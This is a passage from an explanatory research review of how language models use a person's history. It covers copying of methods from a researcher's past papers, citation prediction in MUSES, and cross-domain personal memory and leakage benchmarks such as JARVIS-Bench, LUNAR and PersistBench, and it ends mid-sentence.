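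If "lazy" means too little effort, longer reasoning should help. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models on 11 sets of problems, with and without irrelevant material in the prompt. When the extra material was an unrelated chat history, average scores fell by 16% to 29%. When it was a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it, scores fell by 30% to 44% for six of the models and by 81% for the weakest. (These are harmonic means, which give great weight to a model's worst task. With an ordinary average, the 81% would be about 45%.)

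In these noisy conditions, accuracy fell as the models used more reasoning tokens, whereas it should have risen if the problem were simply a lack of effort. Part of the explanation may be that confused models reason for longer. But longer reasoning is also not necessarily more abstract, because much of it can be copied from the prompt. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured seven models on long mathematical problems and found that 20% to 44% of the three-word sequences in their reasoning came from the prompt, even at the shortest prompt length tested. The share rose with prompt length in all seven. Much of this copying may be harmless, since mathematical reasoning has to restate facts from the problem.

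The evidence is stronger for a narrower version of the claim, that models often fail to extract a general principle from examples. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested models on puzzles in which one rule explains several worked examples. Models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes gave a separate rule for each example. The Qwen-3 proposal similarly has a component for each borrowed technique and nothing that unites them.

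*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) is closer in design to the researcher benchmark. The experimenters wanted models to reproduce the limits of human memory, so they showed them complete results from five people. Results from the same memory test made the models more humanlike, but results from a different memory test, clearly labelled as such, gave no comparable improvement. Limited memory affects both tests, so a model that had learned the principle from one could have applied it to the other. Gu and colleagues make the same argument about researchers, where the shared trait is much more open to dispute.

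The averaging hypothesis explains why models ignore the history better than it explains why they copy methods. A model that reproduces the typical writer would produce a generic plan like the one in Qwen-3's reasoning, not predicate-aware embeddings, which came from the prompt and which almost nobody would propose for this problem. Next-token training also encourages a model to some extent to infer who is writing, because that helps predict the next word.

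The same training may encourage copying for a simpler reason, which is that real documents repeat themselves. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked five models simple factual questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, after an unrelated fact or a single random word. Words that had appeared in the prompt became more probable as answers, often by a factor of 10 to 100, though usually from a very low starting probability. The experiment tested single words in small, older models, so it is only weak evidence about copying entire methods. But it does show that these models favoured words from the prompt even when they were irrelevant to the question.

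It also counts against preference training as a necessary cause, since GPT-2 XL and the base versions of Llama showed the effect without such training. Rewards can still change how strongly irrelevant text affects a model. When Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with rewards for correct answers, its average score with an irrelevant chat history rose from 34.8 to 39.2. An added reward for identifying the helpful information raised it to 40.8. That training teaches a model to discard irrelevant text, but a simulation of our researcher has to discard the techniques in *ConjNLI* while keeping whatever they reveal about the person.

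Disabling the components responsible for copying would have the same problem. Niu and colleagues traced the effect to between 3% and 10% of the models' attention heads, which move information from one place in a text to another. With those heads switched off, the models answered much as if the distracting context weren't there. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) also identifies heads through which irrelevant context weakens support for the right answer. A broader intervention in the middle layers restored that support but also removed the benefit of useful context. A persona-conditioned model treated this way might stop copying *ConjNLI* only because it had lost access to the history.

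### Other explanations for the same behaviour

The prompt may invite copying by offering the old papers only as "inspiration". But the wording can't be the only cause, because models stay close to supplied papers even when told to produce something new. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas from sets of five seed papers, using five systems that were all prompted for novelty. They measured each idea's distance from the average of its seed papers in a space of meanings, where 0 means the same direction. The AI ideas averaged 0.322, and later human papers that cited at least one of the seeds averaged 0.410. The human figure may be somewhat inflated, since a paper can cite a seed in passing and be about something else.

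The choice of system mattered a great deal, however. A single plain request for a novel idea gave a distance of 0.265. Agent Laboratory, a system whose prompts call for ideas "unlike anything seen before", reached 0.382, which closes about four-fifths of the gap to the human papers. It also has several agents discuss and revise each idea, so the gain can't be attributed to the instruction alone. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested instructions more directly and found that telling models to think outside the box made their ideas moderately more novel, though they still converged on familiar solutions. Labeling something as a failure may have even less effect on small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that models with up to 1.7 billion parameters became more likely to repeat a software command after seeing it in the prompt, and marking the command as a failure didn't undo this. A better prompt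 would probably reduce copying in the researcher benchmark, but not eliminate it.

Two papers may also contain too little information. They describe specific methods in detail, but a habit of thought becomes visible only when it recurs, and it has little chance to do so in two papers. Gu and colleagues point to two traits in our researcher's early work, a wariness of shallow shortcuts and a tendency to start by modelling the object of study. The second fits the teaching paper well, since the teacher there builds a model of its student, but this is easy to see after reading that paper. Someone who had read only *ConjNLI* and the grading paper could just as reasonably have concluded that the researcher likes to combine linguistic features with neural networks, which is more or less what Qwen-3 did.

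Adding more papers to the prompt might help the model pick up the person's habits, but it would also give it more techniques to copy. The two-paper limit can't explain the transfer gap on its own, since the in-domain condition also used two papers.

Ignoring the history may sometimes be correct, because a good forecaster should make nearly the same prediction with or without old papers that have little bearing on the new one. Some of the 9% to 11% of proposals that the raters found unrelated to the researcher may reflect sensible caution. There is some evidence that models can discount distant material. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave models irrelevant evidence with factual and mathematical questions. Evidence from a completely different field moved their confidence and accuracy less from the no-evidence level than irrelevant evidence from the same field did. Lee and colleagues likewise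 found that look-alike passages did more damage than unrelated chats in every model. Closely related but unhelpful passages can do harm even when the right information is also available. In *The Distracting Effect* (2025), the most distracting passages lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points although the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

A change of topic within AI research could fall into this middle range, where the old papers look relevant enough to use but aren't. One result from the researcher benchmark doesn't fit this explanation, because papers by random authors lowered similarity more than the researcher's own old papers did, even though they were usually further from the new topic. This is likely because a researcher's own papers contain some useful material, which offsets part of the distraction, whereas Lee and colleagues filtered their distractors to make sure none of them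 helped.

Rational discounting can't explain the loss of similarity. A model that fully discounted the distant papers would score the same as it did with no history, but nearly all the models scored lower, so by this measure they discounted those papers too little.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

These explanations predict different results, and fairly small changes to the benchmark would test them. The table assumes that each run also has a matched control, so that a gain from better information about the old topic isn't mistaken for a gain from knowledge of the person.

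| Change to the experiment | Result to look for | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what this researcher would do, and allow old methods only where the researcher would reuse them | Copying falls sharply | The "inspiration" prompt caused much of it |
| Supply 15 old papers instead of two | The person signal grows with the number of papers | Two papers were too few to reveal a style |
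| Keep the old backgrounds and motivations but remove the approaches and solutions | Similarity rises above the no-history score | Concrete methods were crowding out useful traits |
| Run a base model and its preference-trained version on the same papers | The trained version copies much more | Rewards for surface behaviour contribute |

Choosing different test papers would be the most informative change. At present, a model that copies an old method can score well if the researcher happened to reuse it, and nobody can tell whether the model understood the researcher or only copied. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) avoids this ambiguity in a task with an invented language. The model must add two endings to a new word, in a combination that the prompt never shows. One of the wrong answers reuses a combination from an example, so the test can detect copying.

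An equivalent test for researchers would split papers written after a change of topic into those where the researcher kept a characteristic method and those where the researcher dropped it. A model that copies methods would beat its no-history score in the first group and fall below it in the second. A model that ignores the history would match its no-history score in both. Only a model that had learned when this person keeps a method would improve in both groups. Annotators could sort the papers using the approach and solution passages they have already extracted.

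A further run should replace the old papers with only the names of their topics. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test for users whose reading history helps a model sort news articles. Category labels alone reproduced 86% of the accuracy gap between a user's own history and a random user's. If the names "conjunctions" and "answer grading" helped the model as much as our researcher's two full introductions, the model would have taken little from the papers beyond their subject.

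## Predicting what a researcher will read next

A model can fail to simulate a researcher because it uses the researcher's history badly, or because that history contains too little personal information to help with the next project. The proposal experiments can't easily separate these causes, partly because a judge has to decide how similar two plans are. Citations are easier to score because a paper either cites a given work or doesn't. In *MUSES*, Pandey and colleagues tested how well a researcher's publication record predicts the references in their next paper.

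### Ranking 2.33 million papers

The benchmark has 1.04 million cases from all fields of science, 140,278 of them in the test split. Each case has a cutoff, the date of one of the researcher's papers. A system gets only the researcher's publications from before that date, and it ranks earlier papers from a fixed pool of 2.33 million. The correct answers are works cited by the researcher's next paper after the one that sets the cutoff. Because the system doesn't get the cutoff paper, it is in effect predicting two papers ahead.

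The pool makes the task hard, because all but 100,000 of its papers are cited by at least one next paper in the benchmark. A work must also predate the cutoff to count as correct, so the test leaves out anything that appeared while the next project was taking shape, including new results that may have prompted it.

The researcher is the last author on both the cutoff paper and the next one. In many fields, the last author heads the lab. A lab head's record describes a group as much as a person, because different students may have written the papers and picked most of the references. Gu and colleagues chose first authors instead.

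Pandey and colleagues evaluated 24 ranking systems. The simplest, popularity, ranks works by how many citations they had before the cutoff, regardless of the researcher. BM25 is a standard search formula that gives higher scores for shared words, especially rare ones. SPECTER2 turns each paper into a vector and ranks candidates by how close they are to the researcher's own papers. Other systems follow citation links.

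### Removing repeat citations

Researchers often cite the same works from one paper to the next, so a system could appear to understand someone while only listing their old references. Ajith and colleagues saw this in a related task, where systems rank the earlier papers that a team will build on most heavily. Counting the team's past citations worked best for works the team had cited before, and every method did poorly on works the team had never cited. In the same benchmark, systems for predicting collaborators almost never identified a first-time collaborator.

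*MUSES* therefore scores each ranking against three nested sets of targets. The broadest set contains every eligible work that the next paper cites. A stricter set drops works the researcher had already cited, and the strictest also drops works that any coauthor from the previous five years had cited. In the running example, suppose the teaching paper cites an inference dataset that *ConjNLI* also cited, a tutoring study that a recent coauthor had cited but the researcher had not, and a psychology paper that neither the researcher nor any recent coauthor had cited. The dataset would count only in the broadest set, the tutoring study in the first two, and the psychology paper in all three.

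The table gives Hit@100, the share of test cases with a correct work in the top 100.

| Works that count as correct | Average number per case | Popularity | BM25 | SPECTER2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cited work | 18.0 | 7.0% | 34.0% | 37.4% |
| New to the researcher | 16.3 | 5.2% | 29.7% | 32.3% |
| Also new to recent coauthors | 14.3 | 2.5% | 26.8% | 29.0% |

Repeat citations make up only about a tenth of the targets, but some methods depend on them heavily. One system ranks works by how often other papers cite them together with the researcher's papers. It put a correct work in its top ten for about 15% of cases in the broadest set and under 2% in the strictest.

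Scores also fall across the sets because there are fewer works to find. Pandey and colleagues calculated the scores they would expect after removing the same number of targets at random. On works new to the researcher, SPECTER2 would then have scored about 35.2% rather than 32.3%, so more than half of the drop on that set comes from new works being harder to predict. When the set narrows further to works new to coauthors, the expected score was 29.7% and the actual score 29.0%, so most of that further drop comes from having fewer works to find.

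For works new to the researcher, the seven history-based systems that Pandey and colleagues feature succeeded in 30% to 37% of cases, compared with 5% for ranking by popularity. A random list of 100 would succeed in roughly one case in a thousand. The systems' lists are useful starting points but too incomplete to serve as reading lists. On average, SPECTER2's top 100 contained only 9% of the new works that the next paper cited. In 36% of cases, none of the 24 systems put any new work that the paper cited in its top 100.

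### Asking the authors what shaped their papers

A reference list mixes formative works with background and courtesy citations. To separate them, Pandey and colleagues wrote to corresponding authors about 12,681 papers and asked which works had most directly inspired each paper's central hypothesis or method. Each invitation listed up to eight of the paper's references, and authors could also name other works. Authors replied about 2,295 papers, of which 1,633 had enough data for a test.

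SPECTER2 ranked at least one of the named works in its top 100 for 52% of these papers, compared with 37% for ordinary citations, even though there were only 2.4 named works to find per paper rather than 18. The works that researchers regard as formative may therefore be closer to their past work than the rest of their references. But a good deal of these hits were works they had already cited. Among papers with at least one named work new to the author, SPECTER2 found such a work for 30%.

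The survey overrepresents the life sciences, which supplied 55% of its cases but 19% of the benchmark's papers. Computer science and mathematics together supplied only 65 cases, and SPECTER2 succeeded in 32% of them, with a confidence interval from 22% to 45%. This might mean that fast-moving fields are harder to predict, which would matter for a benchmark of AI researchers, but 65 cases are too few to tell.

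The replies also suggest that published papers are an incomplete record of how their authors think. Papers with complete reference lists left out 11% of the named works. Pandey and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise passages that describe building on an earlier work's ideas, framing or methods. It flagged such passages for only 7.6% of the named works for which they had the citing text. Classifier errors probably don't explain this, because two people read the passages for 40 of the unflagged works and found no such description. Gu and colleagues took their evidence of researchers' thinking from introductions, which may well omit where the idea came from.

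### Histories of similar researchers

Predictions based on a researcher's history could beat those based on popularity just because the history reveals the researcher's field. Pandey and colleagues therefore replaced each history with those of three similar researchers, a control missing from Gu and colleagues' benchmark. Candidates had to have the same year, the same recorded field for the cutoff paper and a record of roughly the same length. From these candidates, Pandey and colleagues chose the three whose average paper vectors were closest to the original researcher's, excluding anyone who shared an earlier paper with that researcher.

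Their main measure was nDCG, which gives more credit to correct works near the top of a ranking:

nDCG = (sum of 1 / log₂(r + 1) over the ranks r of the correct works found) / (the same sum for a perfect ranking)

In nDCG, a correct work at rank 1 adds 1 to the numerator, one at rank 3 adds 0.5, and one at rank 100 adds about 0.15. On works new to the researcher, nDCG over the top 1,000 was 6.3 to 6.9 times as high with the researcher's own history as with the matched histories, depending on the system. The advantage held for every set of targets and for BM25, which has no trained parameters and so can't have memorised anyone's references.

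SPECTER2's success rate on new works was 27 percentage points higher with the researcher's own history than with matched histories. The matched histories had a success rate of about 5%, the same as recommending by popularity, so almost all of the gain over popularity would then come from information specific to the researcher. Other controlled comparisons have found a much smaller personal component.

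The matches were probably too loose to support that interpretation. A colleague who works on the same narrow problem should be a far better guide to its literature than a list of the most cited papers in science, yet the matched histories found a new work no more often than that list did. Matching on an average vector can fail when someone has several interests, because the average of two subjects may be close to neither. The rule against shared papers also removes close collaborators, who often have the most similar interests.

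Matches were even poorer in the survey data, where the replacements came only from other respondents and did not have to share a field with the person they replaced. Predictions based on the replacements' histories included almost none of the named works. A loose match makes the person signal look larger, because knowledge of a narrow topic is counted as knowledge of the person.

Self-citation may inflate the signal further. The stricter target sets exclude works the researcher has cited, but their definitions don't exclude the researcher's own papers, so a recent paper that the researcher hasn't yet cited would count as new. If that paper is also in the history, a system that compares candidates with each past paper will rank it at or near the top. A matched history can't contain it, because of the rule against shared papers. Pandey and colleagues don't report how many targets are the researcher's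 own papers, but a rerun without them would be easy.

Even so, these problems probably don't explain all of the sixfold difference. A researcher's publication record does seem to contain information about what they will cite that the records of broadly similar researchers lack. It is unclear how much of that information reflects more than a narrow specialty.

### Adding the next paper's title and abstract

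Pandey and colleagues also measured how much better the systems do when given information about the next project. They added the next paper's title to the history, then added its abstract as well. Neither would be available in a real forecast. The table gives the share of cases with a new work in the top 100.

| System | History only | History and title | History, title and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
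| BM25 | 30% | 40% | 77% |
| SPECTER2 | 32% | 54% | 65% |
| GritLM | 36% | 62% | 75% |

GritLM is a general-purpose language model that can also produce vectors for search. A single title added more than 20 percentage points for both GritLM and SPECTER2, nearly as much as the whole history had added over popularity. Titles from other researchers' papers in the same field and year made the results slightly worse, so the benefit came from the right title rather than from extra text. The gains remained after Pandey and colleagues excluded papers whose title or abstract named a target.

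This suggests that much of the information missing from the history was the topic of the next project. If our researcher's past papers are about conjunctions and grading, a title about language models that teach would lead a search to papers on tutoring and explanation. Neither of the past papers would do that reliably.

The title was less useful for the works that authors said had inspired them. On those that were new to the author, SPECTER2's score rose from 30% to 37% with the title and to 47% with the abstract. One likely reason is that a reference list contains a lot of standard background on the paper's topic, which is easy to find from the title, while an inspiration can come from a subject the title doesn't mention.

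Pandey and colleagues didn't test the title or the abstract without the history, so their experiment can't show whether the history still helps once the topic is known. The history would add nothing to the title if the title alone also scored 54%, but it would add a good deal if the title alone scored 40%. The closest evidence is the small gain that Ajith and colleagues found from adding authors' earlier papers to a paper's key references, but those references reveal much more about a project than a title does.

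### Recent papers and separate interests

If people's interests drift, old papers should be a worse guide than recent ones. Pandey and colleagues compared using a researcher's whole record with using only the latest 20 papers, but just 5.8% of the cases had more than 20. The full record raised success in the top 100 by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points for three systems that keep papers or groups of papers separate, but lowered it for several others. It made the very top of the ranking worse in every comparison. These results mildly support favouring recent work, but only for prolific researchers.

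A researcher's past papers can be averaged into one vector or split into groups of similar papers, each with its own vector. Using up to 16 vectors instead of one raised SPECTER2's success on new works from 28% to 32%. Eight vectors did almost as well, and 64 did no better. But most researchers in the benchmark have fewer than 16 earlier papers, so in most cases each paper kept its own vector instead of being grouped with others.

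Using a separate vector for each paper wasn't always better than using an average. With GritLM, separate vectors helped slightly in the top ten but reduced success in the top 100 from 37% to 36%. With SPECTER2, they added 7 percentage points in the top ten but only 3 in the top 1,000. Distinct interests could concentrate the benefit near the top in this way. So could finding the researcher's own uncited papers, because a separate vector matches its own paper exactly, unlike an average.

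### A new reference is not a new topic

None of these scores measures a transfer gap, because a paper can cite new works without changing topic. If our researcher had written a third paper on conjunctions, it would still have cited many works for the first time. A next paper can also return to an older interest. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) linked papers that share references. They found that a scientist's publications fall into clear topic groups, and that researchers now switch between topics more often than earlier generations did. *MUSES* includes projects that continue a line of work, go back to one or start something new, but Pandey and colleagues don't report results by how far the next paper moved. The personal advantage could therefore be large when a researcher stays on the same subject and vanish when they change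 it.

The benchmark also tests search systems rather than persona-conditioned models. Some of the systems are built on language models, but they only score existing papers and don't predict what the researcher would do with them. There is limited evidence on whether a model that can reason about the researcher's history would do better. In the team task of Ajith and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent that could search papers, read the authors' histories and follow citations had an nDCG of 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the best fixed method. Newer agents may have improved on that, but the task is evidently hard for agents as well as for simple search formulas.

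Predicting what a researcher will read is also a much smaller achievement than predicting how they think, because two researchers could read the same papers and draw opposite conclusions. BM25 did nearly as well as SPECTER2 with a query of at most 128 words, which for many researchers is little more than a list of their recent titles. BM25 works by matching words, so much of the personal information it used must be about subject matter, such as which protein, dataset or method a researcher works with.

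Still, past papers can contain usable information about a researcher, at least when a system has the whole record rather than the two papers that Gu and colleagues supplied. The findings therefore make it harder to blame failed simulations on a lack of such information. The two tasks also require using that information differently. A search system that matches the distinctive terms in *ConjNLI* may find a paper the researcher will cite again or cite next, whereas a simulation that puts those terms into a teaching plan is copying from the earlier work.

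## Assistants that carry memories from one part of life to another

A researcher who moves from conjunctions to teaching is still doing AI research, but a personal assistant may have to cross a wider gap, such as using someone's gadget reviews to answer a question about their kitchen, or their college years to answer one about their health. It can miss something it should have learned about the person or bring up something irrelevant. Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether history from other parts of life improves an answer, and a fourth tests how often it makes one worse.

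### Predicting kitchen ratings from other reviews

For the cross-domain part of MemoryCD, Zhang and colleagues found 323 Amazon customers who had reviewed books, electronics, personal care products, and home and kitchen goods. Models received a customer's reviews from one or more of the first three categories and had to predict the star ratings that the customer had actually given three home and kitchen products.

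With no history, GPT-5's average error was 0.43 stars and Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.9. Electronics reviews cut these to 0.30 and 0.55. Book reviews helped little, and many of the scores with them were close to those with no history. Zhang and colleagues suggest that buyers of electronics and of kitchen goods care about similar things, such as brand, durability and function. Someone who complains about flimsy headphones may well complain about a flimsy kettle, but knowing that someone likes crime novels is little help in predicting either complaint.

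A simpler explanation, that some people rate everything generously, fits the results only if people rate books by a different standard. Otherwise, book reviews would reveal that generosity too and should have helped about as much as electronics reviews.

When GPT-5 received all three categories together, its error was 0.354 stars. That was lower than with no history, but adding the book and personal care reviews raised the error by about 0.05 stars compared with electronics reviews alone. None of the five memory systems, which select or condense the records, brought the error as low as electronics reviews alone did. A-Mem, which turns records into linked notes, lowered the error from 0.354 to 0.316, while ReadAgent, which compresses them into short gists, raised it to 0.408.

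GPT-5's error was 0.261 when it had the customer's own kitchen reviews, but that figure comes from a separate group of 110 customers, each with more than 500 kitchen reviews, who may be easier to predict. The small difference between 0.261 and 0.30 is therefore not a reliable measure of the transfer gap.

The gap between the same two groups is much larger when the model ranks products by how much the customer would want them. GPT-5's nDCG over the top three was 0.61 with kitchen history and 0.30 with history from the other three categories. The groups again contain different people, but that is less likely to explain a gap this large. One plausible reason is that ratings depend heavily on general standards, which carry over between categories, while choosing among kitchen products depends on what the person already owns and cooks.

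MemoryCD also has no matched control in which GPT-5 gets electronics reviews by another customer with similar purchases, so part of the improvement from 0.43 to 0.30 could come from general information about how Amazon customers rate things. The customers are unusual as well, since each had written more than 200 reviews.

### Removing one part of daily life at a time

*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers more of a person's life than product categories do. For its benchmark, JARVIS-Bench, 42 people logged their days in a phone app for four to six weeks. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, with four options each. On average, 54 models predicted the answers with 34.8% accuracy without the log and 47.2% with the full log.

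The questions cover seven domains, such as food, work and leisure, and an eighth group spans several domains at once. To find out where the useful information was, Zhang and colleagues ran two tests on each of the seven domains. The first removes all events from one domain and keeps the rest of the log. The second starts with an empty log and adds back only the events from that domain. For a domain X, the two results are:

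drop-one effect = accuracy on X questions without X events − accuracy on X questions with the full log

keep-only effect = accuracy on X questions with only X events − accuracy on X questions with no log

A large negative drop-one effect means the rest of the log can't replace the missing events. A large positive keep-only effect means the domain's events are informative by themselves. The table gives the drop-one effects in percentage points.

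| Domain removed | GPT-5, average of three sizes | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | −12.8 | −15.5 | −10.5 |
| Work and study | −6.8 | −10.8 | −7.5 |
| Shopping | −6.4 | −6.9 | −4.1 |
| Food | −6.0 | −6.2 | −3.5 |
| Commuting and travel | −5.0 | −8.8 | −5.8 |
| Social life and wellbeing | −2.5 | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| Daily routine | −0.7 | −1.8 | −0.4 |

Zhang and colleagues ran the keep-only test on the three GPT-5 sizes. All seven domains gained from their own events. Leisure gained the most, at 20.8 points, and work, shopping and commuting each gained more than 10.

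From these results, Zhang and colleagues conclude that leisure is the dominant source of transfer. But both leisure figures measure how leisure events affect answers to leisure questions. The large loss after removing leisure events shows that events from other domains are a poor substitute for them, which suggests weak transfer into leisure. To show that leisure carries over, they would need to report how much leisure events help with questions about food or work. The models answered all 100 questions in every run, so these results should exist, but Zhang and colleagues published only the same-domain ones.

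The benefit that remains after a domain's own events are removed from the log gives a rough estimate of how much the other domains contribute. For the three GPT-5 sizes, the full log raised accuracy by 7.4 points on average, and removing a domain's own events lowered it by an average of 5.7 points, which leaves 1.7 points for the rest of the log. The same subtraction leaves 5.4 of 13.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 9.8 of 14.6 for Gemma-4-31B. Events from other domains may therefore account for about a quarter to two thirds of the benefit, depending on the model. The estimate is crude because the overall gain includes questions that span several domains, and because the domains may not have equal numbers of questions.

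Leisure events alone raised GPT-5's accuracy on leisure questions by 20.8 points, but removing them from the full log lowered it by only 12.8. Either the other domains can raise leisure accuracy by at least 8 points on their own, or the full log works less well than the leisure events alone. The extra events could plausibly distract the model, since the full-size GPT-5 scored 44.7% on all questions with only the first two weeks of the log and 43.4% with the whole log, although most of the other models did better with the whole log.

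Daily routine is a better candidate for transfer than leisure. Events about daily routine help when they are all the model has, but removing them while keeping the rest barely lowers performance. Zhang and colleagues explain that people's other events already imply when they wake up and go to bed. This is a modest kind of transfer, because a log entry about a midnight film is nearly direct evidence that its author was awake at midnight.

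The questions that span several domains were the hardest. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, got 67.1% of them right, compared with 73.2% of all questions, even when it also had a profile of the person and a summary based on their survey answers. But because these questions require evidence from several domains, a model could fail them without being bad at carrying a preference from one domain to another.

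### How much of the JARVIS-Bench log is real

The survey answers and about half of the logged events are real. A language model wrote the other events to fill gaps in the participants' entries, working from a summary of the same survey answers that the tested models must predict. The summary did not name any survey question or answer option, and participants had to confirm that a sample of the finished log felt like a plausible stretch of their own life. However, the generated events deliberately include behavioural clues to some of the answers.

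Zhang and colleagues reran the prediction task for four models with only the real events, and concluded that the synthetic events add to the signal without creating it. However, the synthetic events accounted for most of Gemini 3 Pro's gain. It scored 34.7% with no log, 38.1% with only the real events and 49.1% with the full log, so the real events supplied 3.4 of the 14.4 points it gained. For Qwen3.6-27B they supplied 2.6 of 13.1 points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B scored lower with the real events than with no log.

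The drop-one and keep-only tests both used the full log, including the generated events, so the results could largely reflect where the generator put its clues. If it expressed a film preference mostly through evenings at home, for example, leisure events would look essential. Repeating both tests on the real events alone would in principle show whether this happened, but with gains of about 3 points, 42 people may be too few for a clear result.

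### Combining evidence from several domains

Some requests need information from more than one part of life. An assistant might plan someone's weekend better if it has seen both their restaurant orders and their train trips. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 150 simulated users, each with 12 weeks of app records on clothing, food, housing and mobility. A language model wrote the records using anonymised logs from a real service platform as a guide, and the final dataset contains no real records. Most of the 300 requests are also machine-written, in imitation of real ones.

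A language model determined which records mattered for a request by first writing a generic answer. It then identified what information about the user could improve that answer, found or wrote records containing that information, and used them to write a rubric for a good response. GPT-5.1 used the rubric to grade the tested models' responses from 1 to 5 on how much of the relevant personal information they covered and how well they used it.

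Zhang and colleagues tested two conditions on the 188 requests that need at least two domains. They gave a model either the evidence from every relevant domain or the evidence from just one of them, chosen at random.

| Model | One relevant domain | All relevant domains | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.11 | 4.14 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 3.01 | 3.99 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.14 | 4.05 | 0.91 |
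| Gemini Flash | 3.17 | 4.03 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.05 | 3.76 | 0.71 |
| Ling-2.6-Flash | 2.67 | 3.12 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.93 | 2.32 | 0.39 |

The strongest models gained more than twice as much as the weakest. In a second experiment on 58 requests with four pieces of evidence each, the researchers added the pieces one at a time. The top models improved most with the first piece and less with each later one, while Qwen3-0.6B's performance barely changed.

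Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra domains act as noise for the weakest models. Their evidence is that Qwen3-0.6B scored 2.56 on requests that need only one domain and 2.32 on those that need several. But the requests that need several may just be harder. When given the same requests, the model scored slightly higher with all the domains than with one.

However, all 19 models in the main experiment did worse when they had to find the relevant records in the user's complete log than when they were given only those records. Qwen3-0.6B's score fell from 2.41 to 1.81, and Gemini Flash's from 4.02 to 3.90. Weak models' scores tended to fall more, but the largest drop, 0.70, was for Qwen3-32B, which is far from the smallest model. A weak model can therefore benefit from a well-chosen record from another domain but do worse when it has to find that record among hundreds of others.

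Part of the gain in the table comes from the scoring method. The rubric lists personal information from all the relevant domains, so a model that sees only one domain can't mention the rest. Some of Kimi-K2.6's extra point comes from covering items it previously had no way to know. No real user judged whether the additional personal details improved the answer, and there is no real person's choice to compare the answer with. LUNAR therefore tests how well a model combines facts it is given, but provides little evidence about whether it can predict a person in an unfamiliar domain.

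GPT-5.1 also graded how well the answers protected the user's privacy, marking them down for faults such as showing irrelevant data from other domains. Four models, including Gemini Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, personalised well but scored below the midpoint on privacy. Six others, including Kimi-K2.6, scored above the midpoint on both personalisation and privacy, so a model can make strong use of the history without being intrusive.

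### Memories that turn up in the wrong answer

Suppose an assistant remembers that its user once failed a chemistry course. The user asks about a medicine's side effects, and the assistant adds that the answer may be hard to follow given their trouble with chemistry. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, call this cross-domain leakage. They define it as a response inappropriately influenced by a memory that comes from a different domain than the question and is irrelevant to answering it correctly. Useful information from another domain doesn't count as leakage.

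The benchmark has 200 test cases for leakage. Each pairs a question with a list of 4 to 16 remembered facts about the user. The list goes into the model's instructions, much as it does in commercial assistants. A judge model grades how much the irrelevant memories influenced the answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or higher is a failure. Each model answers every question three times and fails the case if any of the three answers fails.

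The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 4%, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had the highest, at 91%. Reasoning had no consistent effect. The reasoning version of Kimi-K2 leaked less than the ordinary version (49.5% against 61.5%), but the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B leaked more (91% against 76%).

A model could avoid leakage by ignoring everything it remembers. As a control, Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 cases in which a good answer needs at least one memory, and counted a failure whenever the model missed some of the relevant memories. GPT-4o leaked in only 13% of the leakage cases but failed 53% of the useful-memory cases, so it may have leaked little largely because it made little use of memories. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the useful-memory cases but leaked in 59.5% of the leakage cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on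 both, with 18% leakage and 2% useful-memory failures. Across all the models, the two rates had only a weak negative correlation (−0.38), which suggests that a model can get better at one without getting much worse at the other.

### Why 53% is not an everyday rate

All the memories and questions in PersistBench are synthetic, and Pulipaka and colleagues chose them to be difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote candidate cases, and a search procedure repeatedly revised them to make three other models fail more often. The researchers then tested the cases on three more models and discarded those whose difficulty didn't carry over. This filter and the removal of near-duplicates reduced 875 cases to 251. Across five models, the failure rate was about 15 percentage points higher after the filter than before it. Human reviewers then removed unnatural cases, but the sample still isn't typical of ordinary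 conversations.

Counting a case as failed if any of its three answers leaks also raises the rate. If 53% of cases fail, the share of individual answers that leak must be between 22% (if all cases are equally risky) and 53% (if some cases always fail and the rest never do). The judge model is also somewhat strict. It found 25 failures in 52 answers, while a person grading the same answers found 20.

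In a further experiment, Pulipaka and colleagues shuffled the memories among the test cases, so that each question came with some other user's memories. Failure rates fell by a factor of between 2 and 12, depending on the model. The original memories were already irrelevant to the questions, so irrelevance alone can't cause most of the leakage. The memories that leak have some apparent link to the question, in many cases a broad theme and in others a shared phrase.

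The worst combination was memories about education with questions about health, which failed at least 61% of the time. A search for failures will find the particular memories and questions that seem to connect, even when their domains generally have little to do with each other. The copying of research methods discussed earlier may have a similar cause, since a researcher's old papers also look relevant enough to use.

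### Grouping memories by domain

One remedy is to filter the memories before the model sees them. When Pulipaka and colleagues kept only memories close in meaning to the question, leakage fell from 50% to zero, but the filter discarded nearly everything and useful-memory failures rose from 20% to 97%. Using a second language model to choose which memories to pass on worked better. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, while useful-memory failures rose from 19% to 27%.

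Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, left all the memories in the prompt and changed only how they were arranged. Instead of one long list, the model received them in groups under headings such as "health", "finance" and "education". They tried three arrangements on seven models, using the PersistBench cases:

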